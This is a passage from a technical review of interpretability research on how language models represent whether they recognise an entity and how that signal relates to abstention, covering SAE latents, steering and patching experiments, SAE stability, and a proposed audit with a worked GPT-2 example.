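- Downstream rescue first edits an earlier layer so that the model declines fewer questions about unknown entities. It then restores the feature's natural value at a later layer, with the first edit still in place. If the first edit worked through the feature, abstention should return.

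Let $A_u$ and $A_k$ be the abstention rates for unknown and known entities without any edit. The three scores are

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{A_{k,\text{installed}} - A_k}{A_u - A_k}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{A_u - A_{u,\text{removed}}}{A_u - A_k}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{A_{\text{restored}} - A_{\text{edited}}}{A_u - A_{\text{edited}}}$$

Suppose a model declines 70 of 100 questions about unknown entities and 20 of 100 about known ones, so the contrast is 50. If installation raises the known-entity count from 20 to 30, its score is 10/50 = 0.2. If removal lowers the unknown-entity count from 70 to 40, its score is 30/50 = 0.6. If an early edit lowers the unknown-entity count from 70 to 30 and restoring the feature raises it to 38, the rescue score is 8/40 = 0.2. A feature that accounted for the whole contrast would score 1 on all three.

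Installing a feature and removing it can give different answers because a feature rarely works alone. If a model declines when *either* of two signals is on, installing one makes it decline, but removing one changes nothing while the other is still on. If the model declines only when *both* are on, removing one makes it answer, but installing just one does nothing. Che and Li therefore use installation to test whether a feature is sufficient, and take the higher of the other two scores as the measure of whether the model uses it.

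Che and Li got high scores when they ran the same tests on 147 features that other researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M (for example, choosing "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses"). These features scored 0.95 for both installation and removal, and 0.88 for rescue. The rescue score fell to 0.56 when Che and Li used a different method to write the same values into the model, so the scores depend partly on how the edit is made.

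### The two published latents

For the entity latents, Che and Li used 148 pairs of questions. Without edits, Gemma 2 2B declined 86 of the questions about unknown entities and 45 of those about known ones. These are the scores, with 95% intervals:

| Latent | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Known-entity latent | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |

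Swapping in the unknown-entity latent's value made the model decline 13 questions it had answered and answer 8 it had declined, a net increase of five declined questions. The swaps changed the latent by 4.6 units on average, about 1/25 of the change made by the published steering.

No interval in the table clearly excludes zero, but the intervals are wide enough that each latent could account for a quarter to over a third of the contrast on one test or the other. The experiment makes it very unlikely that either latent accounts for most of the difference between known and unknown entities at this token. Che and Li didn't run the rescue test on these latents.

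A second experiment gives a more precise result, though it measures recall and not abstention. The same question can use a common or a rare name for an entity, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Over 500 pairs of names, Gemma was right 11.2 percentage points more often with the common name, which also raised the known-entity latent. Che and Li then asked the question with the rare name and copied in values from the common-name version:

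| What they copied | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The known-entity latent's value | −0.2 (−2.0 to 1.6) |
| The whole residual stream at that token and layer | +10.6 (7.2 to 14.0) |

The vector carried almost all of the common name's advantage, but the latent contributed hardly any of it. This counts against the proposal that the known-entity latent, at least at its natural values, helps later attention heads retrieve facts. The whole vector also contains the facts themselves, so finding the advantage there doesn't show that some other familiarity signal was responsible.

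To check whether the method was too weak to find anything in Gemma, Che and Li built a direction from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model to answer or to refuse. Setting this direction to its average value on the "refuse" prompts raised refusals by 29 percentage points on 100 new prompts (18 to 39), so an edit within the natural range can have a large effect. However, they made this edit at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to reply, while the entity edits came earlier, at the name.

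The same control shows that removing a direction in only one place can miss much of its effect. Removing the refusal direction at one token in one layer lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every token and layer lowered them by 45. So a low removal score at the name's last token doesn't contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who found that Gemma declined far fewer questions after they edited its weights so that it could not write in the unknown-entity direction anywhere. Their result is still the best evidence that Gemma's abstentions depend on that direction somewhere in the network.

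### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

A single latent may capture only part of a signal that the SAE has split among many, so Che and Li also tested a dense direction, the difference between the model's average vectors for known and unknown entities. They computed it in layer 15, at the last token of the name, using entities that didn't appear in the test.

| | Gemma 2 2B (148 pairs) | Llama 3.1 8B (400 pairs) |
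|---|---|---|
| Abstentions, known entity, unedited | 45 | 120 |
| Abstentions, known entity, after installation | 56 | 280 |
| Abstentions, unknown entity, unedited | 86 | 299 |
| Abstentions, unknown entity, after removal | 61 | 287 |
| Installation score | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) |
| Removal score | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| Rescue score | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |

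Llama seems to behave like the model that declines if either of two signals is on. Making a known entity look unfamiliar produces almost the full rate of abstention, but making an unknown entity look familiar hardly reduces it. Some other signal, or a later layer that compensates for the edit, seems to keep Llama declining. Gemma is closer to the model that needs both signals to decline. Removing the direction eliminates more than half of the contrast, but installing it reproduces only about a quarter. The low rescue score suggests that the early edit affected abstention mostly through other pathways.

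These results are the strongest evidence that familiarity affects abstention in ordinary use, because the edits used values that the model produces by itself. The contrast between the dense direction and the latents is clearest in Gemma, where both were tested on the same questions. Removing the dense direction prevented a net 25 abstentions, compared with 3 for the unknown-entity latent and 8 for the known-entity latent, so the published latents are evidently a small part of whatever Gemma uses.

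It's less certain that Gemma uses familiarity itself. A difference between averages reflects everything that tends to separate the two groups, including spelling and the kinds of names involved. The two questions in each pair are also about different entities, whereas the sentences in the grammar test differed only in singular versus plural.

### A signal that detects perfectly and steers backwards

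*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reaches a more negative conclusion about the same Gemma model. Galeone and colleagues asked it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onward, a probe at the last token of the question separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1. But steering with the average difference between the two groups' activations made the model fabricate more answers.

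Some of the perfect score may come from the names, since "Norlandia" sounds invented. But the output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. The model almost certainly had the information to decline more often than it did.

Galeone and colleagues also built two directions from the model's output vocabulary. The first, which they call the detection direction, favours cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately", over confident ones, such as "Paris". The second, the intervention direction, favours words of refusal, such as "cannot", over compliant ones, such as "Yes". Pushing along the detection direction lowered the share of made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. A mixture of the two, made by rotating the first 15 degrees towards the second, raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler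 inventions, such as a fictional treaty. The mixture caused one false refusal in 55 real questions.

This result is useful in practice, but a direction built from words like "Unfortunately" makes cautious replies more likely regardless of what the model recognises, so its success is only weak evidence about familiarity.

The paper's main geometric claim is also weaker than it looks. The cosine similarity between the two vocabulary directions is 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested. Galeone and colleagues read this as a stable sign that detecting an invented entity and refusing to discuss it are separate. However, the word lists overlap. The detection direction has five favoured and five disfavoured words, and the intervention direction has four of each. Both favour "I" and disfavour "The", while "It" is favoured in one and disfavoured in the other. If all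 words had vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the shared words alone would give

$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{10}{25}}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{16}}} \approx 0.11$$

Real word vectors are less tidy than the calculation assumes, but it shows that a cosine similarity near 0.12 could come mostly from the choice of words. That would also explain why the similarity is almost the same in the base model (0.1197) and the chat model (0.1200). Galeone and colleagues found that cosine similarity doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

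Their behavioural finding holds despite this objection. A direction can separate real from invented entities perfectly and still shift the model's behaviour the wrong way, so accurate detection is no evidence that the model uses that direction.

### Why steering worked in Gemma 4

Brzezinka also steered with a difference between averages, but in Gemma 4 12B it worked in the expected direction and could push abstention all the way to 100% or to zero. The table compares the three experiments that used a direction of this kind:

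| | Galeone and colleagues | Che and Li | Brzezinka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 4 12B |
| Groups compared | Real and invented entities | Entities the model can and can't answer about | Well-known athletes, and obscure or invented ones |
| Where they recorded the vectors | End of the question | End of the name | End of the question |
| Where they edited | During generation | End of the name, layer 15 | Every token, layer 30 |
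| Effect on abstention | Wrong direction | Expected direction, partial | Expected direction, complete |

The size of the push is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. Brzezinka eliminated abstention with a push of 13% of the residual stream's norm in one layer, while Galeone and colleagues usually used about 21% in each of the last six layers. A weak push also wouldn't explain why their direction had the opposite of the expected effect.

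The way each study built its direction is a more plausible explanation. Brzezinka asked the same question about every athlete, so the average difference had to come from the names. Galeone and colleagues used questions about capitals, science, culture and geography, and suspect that their average reflected differences in prompt structure.

Token position and layer depth could also matter. Galeone and colleagues did most of their steering in layers 20 to 25, the last six in Gemma 2 2B, and the reply may be largely determined by then. Brzezinka edited a middle layer, as did Che and Li, whose results show that a known–unknown direction can shift abstention the right way even in the small Gemma model. Model size therefore probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Separating these explanations would require varying the direction, the layer and the token one at a time in a single model.

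Brzezinka's experiment has its own limits as evidence that the model ordinarily uses these features. The push acts on every token, including those of the reply, so it could change how the model writes as well as how it reads the question. Brzezinka acknowledges this and says that a test of ordinary use would need to edit only the end of the question, using athletes who weren't used to build the direction.

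Gemma 4's unedited behaviour gives some support to a natural link between familiarity and abstention. In Brzezinka's earlier Bielik study, Gemma 4 declined to answer in all five samples for 28 of 42 obscure real athletes, 24 of 42 invented ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones. The similar rates for obscure and invented athletes are what we would expect if abstention follows familiarity. The seven well-known athletes also tended to have the weakest familiarity signal in their group, and the signal identified them with an AUROC of 0.955. However, that result rests on only seven athletes, and the signal predicted abstention poorly among the obscure and invented athletes, with an AUROC of around 0.6.

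In those two groups, later layers predicted abstention much better, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Brzezinka extracted a separate refusal direction from layer 44. Steering against it cut abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 36%, but steering along it did not change abstention on well-known ones. The middle layers may therefore represent how familiar a name is, and the late layers whether the model will decline. Familiarity would then be one of several inputs to that decision.

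### Models that have the signal and never decline

Bielik 11B, Qwen3 14B and PLLuM 12B never declined to answer in Brzezinka's tests, so familiarity didn't determine whether they abstained. It might still affect recall or the content of false answers, which this experiment didn't measure.

Even in Gemma 4, the link depends on the topic. The model declined in 52 to 64% of its answers about real athletes, writers and musicians, but in only 3% of those about real cities. Brzezinka describes this as caution about biographies in addition to the familiarity signal. The model could have learned this caution from training examples that discourage made-up claims about people. The same level of familiarity probably leads to different behaviour for a footballer and a town.

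In Vicentino's replication in Qwen3.6-27B, steering with a single latent had no effect on refusal calibration. Vicentino then switched off 200 latents at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary, and the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than for random sets of 200. The size of this effect is not good evidence of a mechanism for abstention, because the edit damaged the model's answers and did not improve its choice of which questions to decline. When Claude checked the replies about known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and right answers had fallen from 8% to zero.

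The result suggests that some of those latents help the model avoid false answers, but it doesn't show that they do so by tracking familiarity. Only 8% of the model's answers were right to begin with, so the model was not reliable about the "known" entities.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models with up to 7 billion parameters along directions that predicted wrong answers to trivia questions. The steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. This is a different kind of failure and less relevant than it might seem, because steering can't make a model produce a fact it never learned. The experiment also counted only corrections, not abstentions, so it leaves open whether the same steering would have made the models more likely to decline to answer.

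### When the signal to abstain comes too late

If a model has information that it should decline, something must outweigh it when the model answers anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network on each side. Just before the model writes its first token, they compare the highest logit among words that would begin an answer with the highest among words that would begin an abstention:

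$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The residual stream is a sum, so the margin is roughly the sum of one contribution from each attention head and MLP layer. If two early components contribute +4 and +2 and a late one contributes −3, the margin is +3 and the model answers, even though the late component pushes it towards declining.

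To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, pressure to close every gate. They classed components whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open as promoting abstention, and those whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close as promoting commitment (giving an answer). In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a median of 5.2% of components fell into either group.

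The components that promote answers tend to come earlier. In roughly the first 80% of the layers, contributions favoured answering even on questions the models eventually declined. The margin for those questions dropped sharply only after that. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer unanswerable questions because the late signals to abstain are too weak to outweigh the earlier contributions towards answering.

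Results from amplifying the abstention components support part of this account. Raising their output to up to three times its normal level cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%. Even raising it to 1,000 times didn't bring that share close to zero, whereas amplifying the other group of components 10 times nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions.

However, a weak abstention signal can't be the whole problem. Before any edit, the models also wrongly declined 32% of the answerable questions, slightly more than the share of unanswerable ones they answered. Amplifying the abstention components raised this figure to 41.5%. Strengthening the signal therefore mostly replaced wrongful answers with wrongful abstentions. The models needed to distinguish the two kinds of question better, and the information to do so was available. A small classifier that read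 the components' separate contributions was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin, and it cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7%.

The "commitment" label is also questionable. Removing those components made the models answer more often, with 31.7% of cases switching from abstaining to answering and 3.4% switching the other way. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The components seem to help the models tell these questions apart rather than push them to answer.

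Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody can answer definitively, reading-comprehension questions whose passage lacks the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document missing. None of these questions tests familiarity with an entity. For example, a passage about Marie Curie might not mention where she was born. If asked for her birthplace, the model should respond that the passage doesn't include it, but a gate that responded only to familiarity would let the model answer because her name is familiar.

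## How to find categories that a relation scheme lacks

Researchers found signals for familiarity even though relation schemes leave it out. The same methods might also reveal categories that nobody had thought of, and two groups argue that SAEs and similar tools are especially good for this. Known-entity features support this claim only in part, because people had the idea of a model that tracks its own knowledge before anyone searched for the features.

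### Concepts chosen in advance and concepts found afterwards

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish tasks where the concept is an input, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks where it is an output, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. They argue that SAEs usually do worse than simpler tools on the first kind of task but are powerful on the second.

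The evidence for the losses is good. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on Gemma 2 9B's own vectors. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of the same model. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of request. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new requests. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the vectors also did worse, so the SAE had probably lost some relevant information. The team moved most of its effort away from SAE research.

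Peng and colleagues cite, for the successes, a study by Movva and others of what predicts engagement with news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling or simply asking a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. Movva co-wrote both papers, so this isn't independent support. Unreliable latents do less harm here because, once a concept has a description, researchers can label the headlines for it directly and check whether it predicts engagement, without using the SAE again.

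The division between the two kinds of task is not clear-cut, because SAEs may be convenient for discovery without being necessary for it. Smith and colleagues' SAE helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. Nobody had named that concept in advance, so finding it should count as a discovery. But they think they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods when they looked for spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

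Lindsey and colleagues make a related argument for what they call bottom-up methods. A linear probe may be enough to test a hypothesis about a model, but they expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be harder, especially as models become more capable. Each wrong guess also takes time to test.

Their best example is a rhyming couplet from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with lines ending in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, though the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Changing these features at the line break changed the last word, but changing them at other tokens had no effect. A probe could have tested for this only if someone had thought to look at the line break for the next line's last word.

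Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They report that many of their results surprised them, but acknowledge that they didn't register their predictions beforehand or run a blinded comparison. So it's hard to tell how many of these mechanisms a researcher with a good list of guesses would have missed. They also expect top-down methods to remain useful, particularly if AI systems help generate the guesses.

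### People had the idea first

The idea that a model might represent what it knows predates the SAE searches. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model for this prediction and trained the whole model on the labels.

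The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, learned to make these predictions well. The table gives its AUROC when its training covered only trivia, and when it also covered arithmetic, story completion and Python:

| Questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
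| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture but different training data. On questions that only one of the two answered correctly, the model that was right gave a P(IK) 5 to 7 percentage points higher on average than the model that was wrong. So the prediction contains some information about the particular model, but the gap is small, and general difficulty could account for much of the rest of the prediction.

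Ferrando and colleagues also had the category before they had the latents, because they chose the latents using entities already labelled as known or unknown. In Peng and colleagues' terms, the concept was an input. Peng and colleagues define an "unknown" concept fairly broadly, including familiar ideas that a researcher couldn't have picked out as the answer to a particular question, but "known entity" still doesn't qualify as unknown in this search.

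The search showed where the signals are and how general they are, and it gave researchers directions they could use to test links to attention and abstention. But simpler tools could have supplied much of this. A researcher can train a probe at every layer, or train one on players and test it on films. Che and Li, and Brzezinka, steered with differences between average vectors, which need no SAE. The SAE's advantage was that its directions existed before the labels did. The search could only choose among them, so it had less freedom than a probe to fit accidental differences between the two groups.

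A less prominent search in the same paper fits the discovery argument better. Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of uncertainty in chat models by choosing latents that separated right answers from wrong ones, without labels for uncertainty itself. They then interpreted the best latent from the texts on which it fires. This is close to the method used for the headlines, with errors in place of clicks, although the latent predicted errors only modestly well.

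The Haiku circuit is a better example of details that are hard to guess. Lindsey and colleagues cite the Gemma study as the closest earlier work, so they didn't discover the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names. But in the circuit, the apology is the default and a familiar name turns it off. Someone who knew only about the distinction might have guessed instead that an unfamiliar name turns the apology on. Known-entity features therefore support the claim that these tools can reveal unexpected connections between features, but they are weak evidence that the tools would reveal an unexpected category.

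### How reliable are the dictionaries?

Anyone who searches an SAE for a missing category must assume that the SAE has learned it and that another training run would have too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 vectors, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as present in another run if any direction in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature.

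In the main setup, about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. For JumpReLU SAEs, the type used for Gemma Scope, the figures were 62% and 3% at similar sparsity. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features in the main setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Removing the unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns, such as fragments of words. Some of the instability may arise because different runs divide up the same space differently. Suppose one run learns the direction (1, 0), and another learns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarities are 0.6 and −0.8, so the first direction counts as missing from the second run. But the second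 run's two directions span the whole plane, including (1, 0). Gerasimov and colleagues found that the spaces covered by unstable features were much more reproducible than the features themselves.

A convincing description doesn't guarantee that a latent is real. When the same researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still score well on automatic tests of interpretability, but few of them reappeared across runs. An audit should therefore repeat its search in several SAEs. The top Gemma latents fire on about 0.5% of tokens, which is closer to the average for stable GPT-2 features (0.44%) than to the average for unstable ones (0.18%). This weakly suggests that the Gemma latents are stable too, although the models differ and frequency is only a rough guide to stability.

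Rare categories may be harder to find. Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) made artificial data from known directions and tested whether SAEs could recover them. One common type of SAE learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when there were about 3,000 true directions, but only 0.18 when there were about 12,000. Recovery also got worse when some directions were much rarer than others. Their alternative, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each input instead of using one encoder for all inputs, recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. It was also more consistent across runs on real vision and language models. But nobody knows which artificial setting is most like a real language model, so these results don't show how many of a model's categories an ordinary SAE misses.

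General categories have another problem, called absorption. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to its vector for every person it knows, and also adds (0, 1) for Michael Jordan. Jordan's vector is then (1, 1). An SAE could represent it with two latents, "known person" and "Michael Jordan". But training penalises active latents, and the penalty is lower if a single Jordan latent points along (1, 1). The "known person" latent then stays off for Jordan, even though he is one of the best-known people in the data.

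Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for this problem in six types of SAE trained on images. They linked general latents to specific ones based on how often they fired together. Many of the hierarchies made sense, such as one that went from birds to chickens to roosters and hens. But most had only two levels, and in the standard SAE, about 4% of the latents in the hierarchy were at the third level or deeper. Absorption was common, including a softer form in which the general latent stays on but gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger.

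The tests used only image data, so language models may differ. If absorption affects familiarity, a single "known entity" latent will miss some of the entities it should cover, and researchers should also search for groups of latents. Absorption might also help explain why a direction built from average vectors accounted for more of Gemma's abstentions than either published latent.

### A proposed audit

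The proposed procedure below is meant to check whether a relation scheme lacks any categories. It combines steps from several studies, none of which ran the whole sequence.

1. Choose one relation, and keep the wording of the question fixed. Vary the entity, from famous to obscure, and include invented entities and ones that appeared only after the model's training data ends.
2. Sample many answers to each question. Record how often the model is right, how often it abstains and how much its answers vary.
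3. Try to predict this behaviour from the relation slots alone. If the slots look the same for two entities but the model behaves differently, the scheme is missing something that matters.
4. Search the free latents for those that predict the remaining differences, and check the best ones on new entities. Repeat the search in SAEs from other training runs, and compare the results with an ordinary linear probe.
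5. Repeat the earlier steps with other relations and types of entity, to find out how general the candidate is.
6. Swap the candidate's natural values between questions, as Che and Li did, to test whether the model uses it.
7. Add a slot for the candidate, with labels measured separately for each model. Then return to the third step and see what the scheme still fails to explain.

The linear probe in the fourth step checks for failures of the SAE. If the probe can predict the model's behaviour but no single latent can, the model's activations contain the information and the SAE has either lost it or spread it over many latents.

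The audit still depends on the researcher's guesses about which categories matter. For example, a researcher who includes invented people already suspects that it matters whether the model recognises a name. Researchers could rely less on such guesses by drawing entities at random from Wikidata, or by varying other things, such as the language of the question. But an audit can only reveal categories that vary across its questions and affect something the researcher measures.

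### Working through one birth-city question

AlignSAE's question "Where was Grace Wendy Rivera born?" is a good test case because Yang and colleagues invented everyone in their data, so a researcher who repeats their experiment can decide what GPT-2 learns about each person.

Suppose the researcher generates 1,500 people and assigns them at random to three equal groups. GPT-2 trains on full biographies of the first group and on biographies of the second group that leave out the birth city. It never sees the third group. The researcher then asks where each person was born and trains the SAE on vectors from all 1,500 questions, so that its free latents have a chance to learn the difference. The results might look like this (all of the numbers are invented):

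| Biography in training | Average of birth-city slot | Right answers | Latent A fires | Latent B fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5.0 | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| Without birth city | 4.9 | 2% | 89% | 7% |
| None | 5.0 | 2% | 6% | 5% |

The birth-city slot is almost the same for everyone, so it can't explain why GPT-2 answers correctly for only one group. Latents A and B both help predict correct answers, with AUROCs of about 0.72 and 0.92. The differences are much too large to be luck, even with 10,000 latents to choose from. Spelling can't explain them either, because the same procedure generated all the names and people were assigned to the groups at random.

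Latent A fires for people in GPT-2's training data, even those in the middle group, whose birthplaces the model never learned, so it tracks familiarity. Latent B tracks whether GPT-2 can answer the birthplace question. Without the middle group, the two latents would look nearly identical, and the researcher might add a slot for the wrong one. With a commercial model, outside researchers can't sort people into these groups, so they would have to use invented and recent names and control for spelling.

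The next step is to test whether GPT-2 uses latent A. This GPT-2 doesn't decline questions, so the test can't measure abstention. Instead, the researcher could copy latent A's value from a question about a stranger into the one about Grace Wendy Rivera and check whether the probability of her true birth city falls. Copying the value the other way can't give GPT-2 a birth city it never learned, but might make its guess more confident. If neither swap has an effect, latent A may still be a good description of what GPT-2 represents, but the researcher shouldn't present it as a way to control GPT-2's behaviour.

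Finally, the researcher adds a seventh slot. Since it shouldn't compete with the relation slots, it gets a yes-or-no loss of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{known}} = -y\log\sigma(z_7-b) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(z_7-b)\bigr)$$

Here $z_7$ is the slot's activation, *y* is 1 for a known person and 0 for a stranger, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. AlignSAE's activations can't be negative, so without the offset *b* the lowest possible probability would be 0.5. With *b* = 2, an activation of 5 gives a loss of about 0.05 for Grace Wendy Rivera and about 3.05 for a stranger. An activation of 0 lowers the stranger's loss to about 0.13. Training would therefore turn the slot on for her and off for the stranger, while the birth-city slot stayed on for both.

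### What the extra slot costs

The labels for the new slot become invalid whenever developers retrain the model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models and found 650 test questions that only one could answer and 826 that only the other could. Measuring the labels again for 1,000 people, with six relations and 30 samples per question, requires generating and grading 180,000 answers.

Asking the model would take less work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) pairs each question with a separate prompt that asks whether the model knows the answer and tells it to reply "No" if it is uncertain. But Gemma 2 2B tended to answer "Yes" even for entities it didn't know, so researchers would need to check such replies against real answers before using them as labels.

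A yes-or-no label also throws away information. With a cut-off of one half, a person whose birth city the model gets right in 16 of 30 samples receives the same label as one whose birth city it gets right every time. The loss above also works with fractional labels. If *y* is 2/3, the loss is lowest when the slot's probability is 2/3, which happens at an activation of about 2.69. But fractional labels count lucky guesses as partial knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for any composite number from 1 to 100, where a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time. Similarly, a model that answers "London" for everyone with an English name will score above zero for many people absent from its training data.

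The hardest problem to fix is that a slot for known entities gives one value per person, so it would miss errors like the one Haiku made about Karpathy's paper. A slot based on latent B would do better because it depends on the whole question, as P(IK) does, but it doesn't measure recognition. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, their largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The model could now read the answer, but it had no more stored knowledge of the hall of fame than before. A scheme meant to show both what a model recognises and what it can answer therefore needs a slot for each.
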